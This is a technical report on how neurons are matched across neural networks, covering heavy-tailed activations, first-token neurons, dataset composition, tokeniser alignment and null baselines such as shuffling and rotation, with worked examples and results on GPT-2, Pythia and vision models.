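Neurons that rarely fire are often the easiest to interpret, so excluding those below the minimum loses useful information. In the largest OPT model, Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons that each detect between one and five tokens, usually variants of one word such as "weather". Neurons below the minimum should therefore form a separate group in the results, neither matched nor unmatched.

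### How two mostly unrelated neurons reach a correlation of 0.71

Heavy tails cause a different problem. Suppose two neurons have independent, bell-curved activations with a variance of 1 on 99.9% of tokens. On the remaining 0.1%, the same tokens for both, each has an activation of 50. If q is the share of these tokens and h the activation on them, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{qh^2}{1 + qh^2} = \frac{0.001 \times 2500}{1 + 0.001 \times 2500} \approx 0.71$$

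The 0.1% of tokens supply 99.9% of the numerator of Pearson's formula. The other measures give very different results for the same two neurons:

| Measure | These two neurons | Fully independent neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.71 | 0 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.003 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.008 nats | 0 |
| Jaccard, top 5% of activations | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| Jaccard, top 0.1% of activations | 1.00 | 0.0005 |

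Spearman correlation is almost zero because the extreme activations rank only slightly above the largest ordinary ones. Mutual information equals the entropy of an event that happens on 0.1% of tokens, since from one activation we can infer only whether the other is extreme. A histogram with bins that each hold 5% of tokens loses most of this information because it puts the extreme values in the same bin as the largest ordinary ones, leaving about 0.0002 nats. The average error of such an estimate is larger, about 0.003 nats even with 60,000 samples.

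The Jaccard index depends on the threshold. If each neuron counts as firing on its top 5% of inputs, the shared extreme tokens make up a fiftieth of those inputs, but if the threshold is the top 0.1%, they make up all of them.

Comparing measures takes little computation and can detect this situation. If the activations were jointly Gaussian, a correlation of 0.71 would imply 0.36 nats of mutual information, about 45 times the actual amount.

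The correlation is also unstable in small samples. A sample of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing no extreme token, in which case the measured correlation is close to 0. It is about 0.71 with one extreme token and about 0.83 with two. With 100,000 tokens, of which about 100 are extreme, the standard error falls to 0.02.

Whether 0.71 is too high depends on what the extreme tokens are. If both neurons respond strongly to the word "weather" and otherwise produce only noise, they are good counterparts, and Spearman correlation and the top-5% Jaccard index miss the match. If the tokens produce extreme activations for a reason unrelated to the neurons' ordinary function, the correlation is misleading.

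### First-token neurons

The first token of a sequence is the most obvious special token. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 universal neurons in GPT-2 that respond to it. In OPT, Voita and colleagues found neurons that fire only at the first few positions. The beginning-of-text token causes most of the activations of many other OPT neurons, so Voita and colleagues excluded it when looking for neurons that detect particular words.

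Gurnee and colleagues split their text into sequences of 512 tokens, so about 0.2% of tokens are the first in their sequence. By the formula above, two otherwise unrelated neurons would reach a correlation of 0.5 if both responded to the first token with 23 times the standard deviation of their other activations. If two networks each had 105 such neurons, all 11,025 pairs could have high correlations, and small differences in noise would determine which neurons are paired.

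These neurons may still have a function. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, often put all their attention on the first token. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) summarises several studies of this pattern and how extremely large activations contribute to it. Gurnee and colleagues propose that attending to the first token turns a head off. In their medium-sized GPT-2 model, a typical head reads about 19 times less from the first token than from other tokens. They also identified neurons that increase or decrease a head's attention to the first token.

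The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token. Gurnee and colleagues excluded padding, beginning-of-sequence and newline tokens from their correlations. They don't explain how the 105 first-token neurons still qualified as universal, but these neurons may also respond similarly to other tokens. In vision models, Dravid and colleagues removed class and register tokens, which are extra inputs that don't correspond to any part of the image.

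Excluding the first token removes almost no data, but a neuron that responds only to that token then becomes dead. Such neurons belong in the separate count of dead neurons, with a note explaining why.

### Clipping, logarithms and ranks

Another approach is to transform the activations so that extreme values count for less. Clipping replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit itself. A logarithmic transform replaces an activation x with log(1 + |x|) and keeps its sign. In the example with a correlation of 0.71, the treatments have these effects:

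| Treatment | Pearson correlation afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Logarithm | 0.04 |
| Clipping at ±5 | 0.02 |
| Ranks (Spearman correlation) | 0.003 |
| Removing the 0.1% of tokens | 0 |

Removing the first token is better than applying a general transform. These transforms all remove the first token's effect, but they would equally remove the match between two "weather" neurons. If the activations are the same in both cases, no transform can tell the cases apart. To distinguish them, we have to look at which tokens contribute most to the correlation and exclude the ones that are special for an unrelated reason.

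Transforms can also create problems. Clipping at a neuron's 99th percentile turns every ReLU neuron that fires on less than 1% of inputs into a dead one, because its 99th percentile is zero. Taking a logarithm makes the correlation depend on scale, so it requires standardising each neuron's activations first.

Mutual information and firing overlap need transforms less than Pearson correlation does. Taking logarithms or converting activations to untied ranks does not change mutual information, but clipping can lower it. Firing overlap stays the same if we transform the threshold in the same way as the activations.

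Ranks have a further difficulty with ReLU neurons, because all the zeros are tied. The effect of the tie rule is large. For ReLU neurons that fire on 1% of inputs, the Spearman correlations would be:

| Rule for tied zeros | Two identical neurons | Two unrelated neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Same average rank for all | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Order in the dataset | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Random order, separately for each neuron | 0.03 | 0.00 |

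If the software ranks tied zeros by their position in the dataset, unrelated neurons look almost identical because they get nearly the same ranks on the inputs where both are silent. Breaking the ties at random makes even exact copies look unrelated.

Average ranks avoid both errors, but for sparse ReLU neurons they make Spearman correlation almost the same as phi, which measures firing overlap and is faster to compute. The inputs on which a neuron is silent all share a rank near the middle, and the inputs on which it fires all have ranks near the top. For a neuron that fires on 10% of inputs, differences in how strongly it fires account for only 0.4% of the variance in ranks.

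GELU neurons have few exact ties, but their ranks can be misleading. A weighted sum of −3 gives an activation closer to zero than a sum of −0.5, so the more negative sum gets the higher rank. Ranking the weighted sums instead of the activations avoids this reversal.

### Are shared neurons selective, or does the score favour selective neurons?

Gurnee and colleagues measured the excess correlation of neurons in two GPT-2 models and Pythia-160M. A neuron's excess correlation is its best correlation with a neuron in another network minus its best correlation after that network's layers are randomly rotated. Compared with other neurons in the same layer, those with an excess correlation above 0.5 had larger weights and strongly negative biases, so they fired less often. Their weighted sums were usually negative but occasionally very positive, which gave them high kurtosis and high skew (a measure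 of asymmetry). The weighted sums of most other neurons were close to a bell curve.

One explanation is that networks share neurons because those neurons are selective. To describe this, Dravid and colleagues model each neuron's activation as a contribution from one feature plus interference from others. Let s be the variance of the feature's contribution divided by the variance of the interference. If the interference is independent between the networks and s is the same in both, two neurons for the same feature have a correlation of s / (1 + s). A neuron devoted to one feature has a high s and therefore a strongly correlated counterpart in the other network. A neuron that mixes many features has no counterpart because each network mixes them differently.

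Another explanation is that the score favours heavy-tailed neurons. The example with a correlation of 0.71 uses the same formula with s = 2.5, so two bell-curved neurons with the same s would also score 0.71. Heavy tails therefore don't raise Pearson correlation by themselves. But heavy-tailed neurons can reach a given score by agreeing on only a few unusual tokens, which is probably easier than agreeing across the whole dataset, as bell-curved neurons must. Subtracting the rotated baseline could add to this advantage, because a random mixture of many neurons is unlikely to resemble a neuron that fires on one rare feature.

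Dravid and colleagues found some evidence in the weights for the first explanation. For each neuron in the Pythia models, they measured how similar its outgoing weights are to the output vector of every token in the vocabulary. High kurtosis in these similarities means the neuron affects a small set of tokens. Average kurtosis rose with model size for shared neurons and stayed near zero for the rest. Since this measure uses no activations, heavy-tailed activations can't produce the result directly.

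Their evidence from vision models is weaker on this point. GPT-5.4 judged whether the 20 images that activated each neuron most strongly had a single feature in common. As model size increased, the proportion that passed rose among shared neurons and fell among others. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 predicted with 79% accuracy whether new images would activate a neuron, compared with 50% by chance. But these judgements rely on a neuron's strongest responses, which also dominate the Pearson correlation of a heavy-tailed neuron.

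When Dravid and colleagues scrambled one network's inputs, they found at most about 100 pairs. Scrambling preserves the distribution of every neuron's activations, so this result shows that heavy tails alone don't produce most of the matches. But scrambling also destroys any agreement on first tokens or other unusual inputs, so it can't show how many matches depend on those.

One could separate the two explanations by adding artificial counterparts to network B. These would be copies of some heavy-tailed and some bell-curved neurons from network A, with independent noise added so that all the copies have the same s. One would then run the full matching procedure, including the rotated baseline. If it recovers both kinds equally often, the lack of bell-curved neurons among the real matches reflects a difference in what the networks learn. If it recovers the heavy-tailed copies more often,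 at least part of the pattern comes from the score.

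## How does the dataset change which neurons look alike?

A similarity score depends on the probe dataset as well as the two neurons, so the same pair can score differently on different data. Suppose one ReLU neuron fires on commas and another fires on both commas and French words. Their activations may be identical on English text. If we add French text, the second neuron fires on many tokens where the first doesn't, and every score falls.

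The result depends on how many inputs the dataset contains, what kinds of inputs they are, and what counts as one input.

### How many inputs are enough?

In a small sample, chance can determine which partner scores highest. Suppose a neuron's correlations with two candidates would be 0.50 and 0.48 on unlimited data. If the activations are normally distributed and the n inputs are independent, the standard error of a measured correlation of about 0.5 is 0.75/√n. With 1,000 inputs that is 0.024, so the wrong candidate can easily score higher. With 10 million inputs it is about 0.0002, and the measured order is almost certain to be right. Real text requires more tokens than this suggests, because neighbouring tokens are not independent and many neurons have heavy-tailed activations.

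Dravid and colleagues tested the effect of sample size on two language models of nearly 7 billion parameters each, Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B. They drew samples of between a thousand and 100 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. They ran the full matching procedure on each sample and measured how much each set of pairs overlapped with the set from the next smaller sample. The sets became more stable as the samples grew. The researchers chose 10 million tokens for their main experiments as a compromise between stability and the amount of computation, so some pairs would probably still change with more text.

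A similar test on an image generator and the image model OpenCLIP used between one and 50,000 generated images. The number of pairs levelled off by 50,000 images, and the overlap between successive sets of pairs approached 1. Each image adds hundreds of entries to each activation vector, one per position, but they all come from the same scene, so for vision models the number of images is a better guide to sample size than the number of entries.

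Comparing each set only with the one before it can make the matching look more stable than it is, because small changes add up. If one pair in twenty changes at each step, almost a quarter of the original pairs could be gone after five steps. Comparing every set with the one from the largest sample would avoid this.

A larger sample also can't correct for the choice of text. All of these samples came from the Pile, so more tokens give more precise estimates for the Pile, but those estimates may not hold for other text.

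### How a shared topic raises a score

Two neurons can be correlated because they respond to the same details, or merely because they are both more active on the same kind of text. To separate the two, divide the probe dataset into domains, such as code and prose. Let $w_d$ be the share of inputs in domain d, and let $\bar{x}_d$ and $\bar{y}_d$ be the neurons' average activations there. The covariance, which is the numerator of Pearson's formula divided by n, is then the sum of two parts:

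$$\operatorname{cov}(x,y) = \underbrace{\sum_d w_d \operatorname{cov}_d(x,y)}_{\text{within domains}} + \underbrace{\sum_d w_d\,(\bar{x}_d - \bar{x})(\bar{y}_d - \bar{y})}_{\text{between domains}}$$

The covariance between two neurons across a dataset with several kinds of text has two parts. The within-domain part shows whether the neurons rise and fall together inside each kind of text, while the between-domain part depends only on each neuron's average activation in each kind.

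Suppose neurons A and B each fire on half of all code tokens, independently of each other, and never on anything else. Suppose also that 12% of the tokens are code, about as many as in the Pile sample that Dravid and colleagues used. With firing recorded as 1 and not firing as 0, each neuron averages 0.5 on code, 0 elsewhere and 0.06 overall. The covariance within domains is zero, because the neurons are independent on code and silent everywhere else. The covariance between domains is 0.12 × 0.44² + 0.88 × 0.06², or 0.0264. Dividing by each neuron's variance, 0.0564, gives a phi coefficient of 0.47.

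The scores change with the share of code, although the neurons stay the same:

| Share of code | Phi | Mutual information (nats) | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 12% | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.004 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

On a mixed corpus, if A fires, the token is code, so B is more likely to fire too. On a corpus of only code, A firing doesn't change the probability that B fires, so both phi and mutual information are zero.

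The Jaccard index stays at 0.33 because it leaves out tokens on which both neurons are silent, and both are silent on every token outside code. The index can still mislead here, because the value expected by chance changes with the dataset. On code, where each neuron fires on half of the tokens, chance alone would give 0.33. On the mixed corpus, where each fires on only 6% of tokens, chance would give 0.03, so the same 0.33 looks like strong evidence of a match.

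The Jaccard index can also change with the dataset. Suppose two neurons fire on the same 10% of code tokens, but in prose each fires on a different 1% of tokens. Their Jaccard index is 1 on code and 0 on prose. It is 0.41 on a corpus with 12% code and 0.83 on one with 50% code. The overall index is the average of the domain indices, weighted by how many inputs in each domain make at least one of the neurons fire.

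The within-domain and between-domain parts of the covariance can have opposite signs. Suppose neuron A's activations are 0 and 1 on two code tokens and 10 and 11 on two prose tokens, while neuron B's are 10 and 11 on the code tokens and 0 and 1 on the prose tokens. Their correlation is 1 within each domain but −0.98 over all four tokens.

Subtracting each neuron's domain average before calculating the correlation keeps only the part within domains, but it would discard some real matches. Two neurons that fire on every code token and nothing else are both code detectors and have a phi of 1 on the mixed corpus. After the subtraction, both are constant and their correlation is undefined. Such neurons may well exist. Gurnee and colleagues found a GPT-2 neuron that is active in medical text, such as research abstracts, but not in other kinds of text.

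The split also depends on how finely we divide the data. If each programming language is its own domain, two JavaScript detectors match only between domains, but they match within a domain if all code is grouped into a single domain.

### Neurons that respond to several things

The dataset's composition matters even more for neurons that respond to several unrelated features, because two networks may combine those features differently. Suppose neuron A responds equally to cats and cars, and neuron B in another network responds equally to cars and boats. If the three features are independent and have equal variance in the dataset, the correlation between A and B is 0.5. If the car feature has v times the variance of each of the others, the correlation is v / (1 + v). It is therefore 0.9 on street scenes where v is 9, and zero on photographs without cars.

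A neuron's best partner can also change with the dataset. Suppose B's network has another neuron, C, that responds to cats and dogs. A's best partner is B in street scenes but C in photographs of pets.

This example follows a theoretical case from Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. They also showed that training can produce such mismatches. They trained pairs of small networks that differed only in their random seed, with 8, 16 or 32 neurons for 64 features, and compared how the networks distributed the features both had learned across their neurons. For almost every neuron, the most similar neuron in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. The features were artificial, so the result doesn't show how often best partners change in large models.

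Even within one network, a neuron can seem to respond to different things on different datasets. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters handling documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie.

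Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text. They suggested that each collection covers only a narrow range of language. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's activations which collection a sentence came from.

They also checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. On any single collection, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, but it held on all four for only 1.9%. If the results on each collection were independent, we would expect about 0.5%, so some associations carry over between collections.

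The study is limited for our purpose because it examined only one network, BERT, and treated each coordinate of BERT's sentence vector as a "neuron", rather than using hidden neurons after their nonlinearity. Random directions in the same space also showed the same effect. Still, the study gives a good reason to distrust pairs found on one narrow dataset. If two neurons share only a response to questions about songs, they could match on Quora and differ on Wikipedia.

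Later studies have often used more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) examined neurons that make a particular next word more likely, and checked that the prompts with the strongest activations came from at least two of the Pile's 22 sources. This is a weak requirement, and the study notes that a neuron could still seem to have a simple meaning if it responds most strongly in only one kind of text.

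### Generated and unfamiliar images

Dravid and colleagues had to use generated images to match image generators with other vision models. To see what difference this made, they matched two models that accept any image, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, once on real images and once on generated ones.

With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated set gave about 93% as many pairs as the real set, and the Jaccard index between the two sets of pairs was about 0.8. So for every 100 pairs found with real images, about 86 remained with generated images, about 14 disappeared, and about 7 new ones appeared.

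This is a modest change, but the test was also fairly mild, because the generated images cover ImageNet's 1,000 categories equally and so show familiar kinds of object. Some of the difference may also come from sampling noise, since two separate samples of real images wouldn't give identical pairs either.

A larger change of dataset can affect some layers much more than others. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared image classifiers with the same architecture but different random seeds, using ordinary ImageNet pictures and 17 sets of unfamiliar images, including ImageNet pictures with an altered style. The networks' early layers were about as similar on the unfamiliar images as on the ordinary ones, but their later layers were less similar, especially on image sets where the networks were also less accurate. A network trained without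 labels showed the same pattern.

Kapoor and colleagues suggest that early layers detect edges and textures, which look much the same across datasets, while later layers depend more on what the network learned to recognise.

This test used the Procrustes score, which rotates or reflects one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible, rather than pairing individual neurons. Reordering neurons is a special case of this, so on the same data no one-to-one assignment can fit better than the best rotation or reflection. The drop in the later layers therefore lowers the upper limit on how well any assignment could fit. The stable scores in the early layers are less informative about pairing, because a rotation can mix neurons, so the best pairs there could change while the Procrustes score stayed high.

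Comparisons of whole layers can also carry over well to new data. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) fitted a linear map from one text-embedding model's output to another's, using text from Wikipedia and film reviews. A classifier built for the target model remained accurate when applied to the mapped output on unrelated tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. Adding 64 or 128 examples from the task closed most of the remaining gap in accuracy. Neuron pairs could still be unstable, because a linear map can combine all the coordinates and doesn't need any one of them to have a counterpart in the other model.

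### What counts as one input?

The same text can give a neuron one value per token, per sentence or per document. Gurnee et al. and Dravid et al. compared activations token by token, or nearly so, while Kapoor et al. used one vector per sentence for language models. These choices can give very different scores for the same neurons.

Averaging over documents can raise a correlation. If 12% of the documents are code and each document has 1,000 tokens, the two neurons that fire independently on half of all code tokens both average close to 0.5 on every code document and 0 on every other document. Their correlation rises from 0.47 over tokens to 0.999 over documents, although they still fire independently within code.

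Averaging activations over each document can also lower a correlation. Suppose two neurons share a signal that varies independently from token to token with variance 1. Each neuron also has its own offset, which is constant within a document but varies across documents with variance 0.1, and the two offsets are unrelated. The correlation across tokens is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Averaging over 1,000 tokens per document reduces the shared signal's variance to 0.001 but leaves the offsets unchanged, so the correlation falls to 0.001/0.101, or about 0.01.

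Both results follow from the covariance formula if we treat each document as a domain. Averaging activations over each document removes the covariance within documents and keeps the covariance between them. Document averages are therefore suited to studying topics, while token activations are better for studying what a neuron detects in a sentence.

Taking each neuron's highest activation in a document can inflate firing overlap, much as counting by blocks of 256 tokens can. Two unrelated neurons that each fire at random on 1% of tokens will both fire at least once in almost every 1,000-token document, so their Jaccard index over documents is close to 1.

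For images, comparing one value per position is stricter than comparing one average per image, as the example of the dog's nose and tail showed. Kapoor and colleagues kept only the value at the centre of each channel's map, which gives one observation per image and takes far less computing than comparing whole maps. A convolutional channel applies the same weights everywhere, so the centre value fairly represents how the channel works. However, the centre of an image doesn't fairly represent what the whole image contains, so a channel that responds to sky, for example, may rarely fire there. Kapoor and colleagues also note that their method may underestimate similarity if one network's response is slightly displaced, though earlier work found that the best displacement is usually close to zero.

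### Aligning different tokenisers

When two language models split text into different tokens, Dravid and colleagues average each neuron's activations between the token boundaries the models share (see the first section). They find these boundaries by recording which bytes of the original text each token covers. In UTF-8, the standard text encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte and é takes two.

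Because the method works in bytes, it doesn't depend on either model's vocabulary, and it still works if a model splits a single character between two tokens.

The averaging can lower the correlation between true counterparts. Suppose two rarely active neurons both detect the ends of certain words and numbers. Half of their firings are on words that both models treat as one token, where both neurons have an activation of 1. The other half are on four-digit numbers, which model A splits into single digits while model B keeps them whole. A's neuron fires only on the last digit, so its average over the number is 0.25, whereas B's neuron has an activation of 1. The correlation is then about 0.86 instead of 1.

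Firing overlap with a threshold of zero stays the same in this example, because both neurons still count as firing on the same stretches of text. Using the highest activation in each stretch instead of the average would also restore the correlation to 1. Using the highest activation is less risky here than for whole documents, because the shared stretches are usually short.

In vision models, enlarging the smaller grid to match the larger one lengthens the activation vectors without adding information, which is another reason to count images instead of vector entries.

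### How to check a match on other data

To measure how much the pairs vary through sampling alone, one can randomly assign whole documents or images to two halves, run the full matching procedure on each, and compute the overlap between the two sets of pairs. Splitting by token would be too lenient, because it would put neighbouring tokens from the same document in both halves. A change of corpus matters only if it lowers the overlap further. For example, the overlap of 0.8 between pairs found on real and generated images would mean little if pairs from two equally large samples of real images also overlapped by 0.8.

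Splitting the data can also correct a bias in the scores. A pairing rule selects the highest of many noisy scores, so the selected scores tend to be too high. To avoid this, Longon and colleagues choose partners on one part of the data and calculate their correlations on the rest. They repeat this over five splits, after removing any unit that is dead in at least one of them.

Pearson correlation is easy to calculate for each domain, because the running sums for separate domains add up to the sums for the whole dataset. One pass through the text therefore gives both the overall correlation and the correlation within each domain. For the GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues compared, separate tables of products for five domains would take about 190 gigabytes in total. Choosing the pairs first and then running through the text again for only those pairs uses less memory.

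The two neurons that fire independently on code would fail this check, because their correlation is zero on code and undefined everywhere else, where neither fires. Two code detectors that fire on every code token would have no defined correlation in either domain, so the domain averages should be reported too.

Small domains may not contain enough firings for a reliable score. Mathematics makes up about 3% of the Pile sample that Dravid and colleagues used, or roughly 317,000 of 10 million tokens. To fire 100 times there, a neuron must fire on about one in every 3,200 mathematics tokens.

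One way to test the pairs is to keep the partners fixed and calculate their scores on text from a different source. The JavaScript neuron mentioned earlier passed a related test. Dravid and colleagues selected it using only the Pile, then tried it on a separate collection of functions in six programming languages. This tested what the neuron detects, not whether the pair stayed correlated.

A lower correlation on the new corpus doesn't necessarily mean that the match was false. Suppose the feature that two neurons share has four times the variance of the unrelated part of each neuron's activation, which gives a correlation of 0.8. If the feature's variance is only a quarter as large in the new corpus, the correlation falls to 0.5, even though neither neuron has changed. It is therefore worth rerunning the pairing on the new corpus to see whether each neuron's old partner still ranks first.

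## How can a real match be told from a chance one?

Every neuron has a highest-scoring partner in the other network, even if nothing there resembles it. A high score is therefore evidence of a match only if it is clearly above the best score the same procedure finds when no true counterpart exists. Researchers estimate that score, called the null baseline, by destroying the correspondence between the networks and running the procedure again.

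### The best of 98,304 chance scores

Suppose two unrelated neurons have normally distributed activations on n independent inputs. Their measured correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 inputs, so it rarely exceeds 0.03. But if a neuron is compared with 98,304 unrelated neurons, the number in GPT2-medium, the highest correlation will typically be about 4.4 standard deviations above zero, or 0.044.

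The number of candidates has only a small effect, because the best chance correlation grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Ten times as many candidates would raise it from 0.044 to 0.049. The number of inputs matters far more. With 100 million independent inputs, the best chance correlation falls to about 0.0004.

Heavy tails and dependence between neighbouring tokens both raise the best chance score. These constructed cases all have 10,000 inputs and 98,304 unrelated candidates:

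| Activations | Best chance correlation |
|---|---|
| Bell-curved and independent | 0.04 |
| Each neuron fires on 10 random inputs | 0.20 |
| Bell-curved, but constant over runs of 100 inputs | 0.42 |

In the second case, about four of the candidates will share two of the neuron's ten firing inputs by chance, which gives them a correlation of 0.20 with it. In the third, the 10,000 inputs contain only 100 independent observations. Neurons that track the topic of a text could come close to this third case.

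This kind of luck can't produce a correlation of 0.5 in a large study between neurons whose activations follow a bell curve. With 100 million tokens in sequences of 512, the highest chance correlation would be about 0.01 even if every activation were constant within each sequence. But unrelated neurons can also correlate for reasons that more data doesn't remove, such as both being more active on code. Whether a baseline detects these cases depends on what it preserves.

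### Three ways to destroy a correspondence

| Baseline | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling one network's inputs | The distribution of each neuron's activations | All agreement between the networks on particular inputs |
| Randomly rotating one network's layers | Aligned inputs and the information in each layer | Individual neurons |
| Using untrained networks | Aligned inputs, architecture and number of neurons | Everything learned in training |

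Dravid and colleagues recorded both networks' activations on the same data, randomly shuffled the positions in one network's recordings, and ran the usual matching. Each neuron kept all its values, but the matching now compared each value with the other network's response to a different input.

Shuffling single tokens also removes the dependence between neighbours. In the example with runs of 100 inputs, it would give a baseline of 0.04 when the baseline should be 0.42. Shuffling whole sequences avoids this. If the sequences have equal length, it also keeps any agreement that comes from position, such as when both neurons respond strongly to the first token.

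For a stricter baseline, one can shuffle sequences only within their own domain, so that code is still compared with code. The last section described two neurons that each fire on half of code tokens, independently of each other, and have a phi of 0.47. Shuffling tokens across the whole corpus gives a baseline near zero, so the pair looks like a match. Shuffling within domains leaves phi at 0.47, which shows that the shared topic explains all of the correlation.

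Rotation instead tests whether a neuron has a counterpart beyond the signals that the two layers share. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each layer's activations by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers, so that every new unit was a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer. Such a matrix is not strictly a rotation, but each mixture points in a random direction, as it would after a random rotation.

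Suppose half of every neuron's variance comes from one signal that all neurons in both networks share, and the other half is unrelated. Any two neurons then have a correlation of 0.5. Shuffling tokens gives a baseline near zero, so every neuron seems to have a match. Rotation gives a much higher baseline, because in some mixtures of neurons the shared signal adds up while the unrelated parts average out. With 4,096 neurons in the layer, the best mixture has a correlation of about 0.68 with the original neuron. The best individual neuron's correlation of 0.5 is 0.18 below that baseline, so this method correctly rejects the match.

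Untrained networks show how much similarity comes from the architecture and the data alone. Such similarity is a particular concern in early layers. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, compared image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. They looked for groups of neurons that could reproduce each other's activations through weighted sums, within a chosen relative error. Most convolutional layers had very little in common by this measure, but layers near the input were more similar. They attributed the greater similarity to the shared input data and the small number of weights in each early filter.

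Filters with few weights are more likely to match closely by chance. For example, a 3 by 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights. If the pixel values were uncorrelated and equally variable, a random filter's best match among 64 other random filters would have a correlation of about 0.45 before the nonlinearity. With 576 weights, as in a second layer that receives 64 channels, the correlation would be only about 0.10. Neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated, which would raise the first figure. Each layer therefore needs its own untrained baseline.

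### Does rotation remove too much?

Rotation probably makes activations nearly bell-curved, so it removes sparsity along with the individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues did not test this, but a simple calculation supports it. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent neurons that each fire at constant strength on 0.1% of inputs. Each neuron has an excess kurtosis of about 995, while a random mixture of all of them has an excess kurtosis of about 0.7, close to the bell curve's 0.

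A sparse neuron can't correlate strongly with a unit whose activations follow a bell curve, even if it fires exactly on the inputs where that unit is highest. The highest possible correlation is 0.58 for a neuron that fires at constant strength on 10% of inputs, 0.27 at 1% and 0.11 at 0.1%. The rotated baseline is therefore always low for sparse neurons, so these neurons can more easily exceed it by a given amount.

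This matters more in some layers than in others. If a layer's neurons are independent and equally variable, a random mixture of them resembles none of them, and the baseline is only about 0.06 for any neuron, sparse or not. If the neurons share strong signals, the baseline can be high for neurons whose activations follow a bell curve, as in the example with 0.68, but not for sparse neurons.

One could correct for this by restoring the distribution after the rotation. Each mixture's values would be replaced with the activations of a real neuron from the same layer, matched by rank, so that the highest activation goes to the input where the mixture was highest. The resulting unit would be as sparse as a real neuron but would still respond to a random mixture of features.

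Shuffling doesn't have this problem, because it leaves each neuron's distribution unchanged. But it also removes the shared signals that rotation is meant to account for, so it's best to use both baselines.

### Baselines for mutual information and firing overlap

Shuffling works for every score in this report. For firing overlap, it gives the chance level at the neurons' actual firing rates, and this level can be high for the Jaccard index. For mutual information, the shuffled scores also include the estimate's upward bias. In the earlier histogram example, where that bias averages about 0.003 nats, the best of 98,304 unrelated neurons would score about 0.0045 nats.

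The shuffled run has to repeat the whole procedure, including any shortlisting of candidates. Otherwise the test compares the best of many real scores with an average chance score.

Rotation is a poor baseline for firing overlap because it mixes neurons with positive and negative weights. The resulting mixture is rarely exactly zero and may be positive on about half of all inputs. With a threshold of zero, its Jaccard index with a neuron that fires on 1% of inputs could then be at most 0.02, and almost any real partner would score higher. The comparison would be fairer if each mixture had a threshold at which it fires as often as a real neuron.

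Mutual information can be calculated for rotated units, but a histogram estimate has a different bias for them. If two neurons each fire on less than 5% of inputs, each fills only two bins, and the bias with 60,000 samples is about 0.00001 nats. Replacing one of them with a mixture that fills all 21 bins makes the bias 20 times as large.

Untrained networks can provide a baseline for any of the scores, but their firing rates may be very different from those of trained networks. A ReLU neuron with random weights and no bias fires on about half of inputs on average. Two such neurons would have a Jaccard index of about 0.33 by chance, which is far too high a baseline for trained neurons that fire on 1% of inputs.

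### Excess correlation in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues combined best-partner pairing with the rotated baseline in 2024. They used five versions of each model, a to e, trained from different random seeds. For neuron i in model a, the excess correlation is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m \in \{b,c,d,e\}} \left( \max_j \rho_{i,j}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{(m)} \right)$$

Here $\rho_{i,j}^{(m)}$ is the neuron's correlation with neuron j of model m, and $\bar\rho_{i,j}^{(m)}$ is its correlation with unit j after rotation. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if this average exceeded 0.5, although they noted that no principled threshold exists. On 100 million tokens, they found:

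| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

(The paper gives 1.23% for GPT2-medium, which doesn't match its own count.)

For each universal neuron, the best correlation in the most favourable of the four other models was on average only 0.105 higher than in the least favourable. A partner found by chance in one model would be unlikely to have an equally good equivalent in the other three, so a single chance match does not explain why these neurons counted as universal.

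The 0.5 threshold applies to excess correlation, which is a neuron's best correlation minus its baseline. A neuron with a best correlation of 0.9 and a baseline of 0.45 therefore doesn't count as universal, while one with 0.6 and 0.05 does. The first neuron may well have a real counterpart, but its activations mostly follow signals that random mixtures also carry. Reporting both numbers as well as the difference would therefore be useful.

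Gurnee and colleagues found a lower share of universal neurons in GPT2-medium than in GPT2-small, and suggested that the share might fall as models grow. But size can't be the whole explanation, because in their results Pythia-160M, which is as small as GPT2-small, has a share close to GPT2-medium's.

### Why 4.16% and 5.71% can't be compared

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* applied the same baseline to five GPT2-small models in 2025, using 5 million tokens. It measured them at three points in training and with three thresholds for excess correlation:

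| Training steps | Share above 0.4 | Share above 0.5 | Share above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The choice of threshold affects the share of universal neurons more than the amount of training does. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduces that share by almost four fifths.

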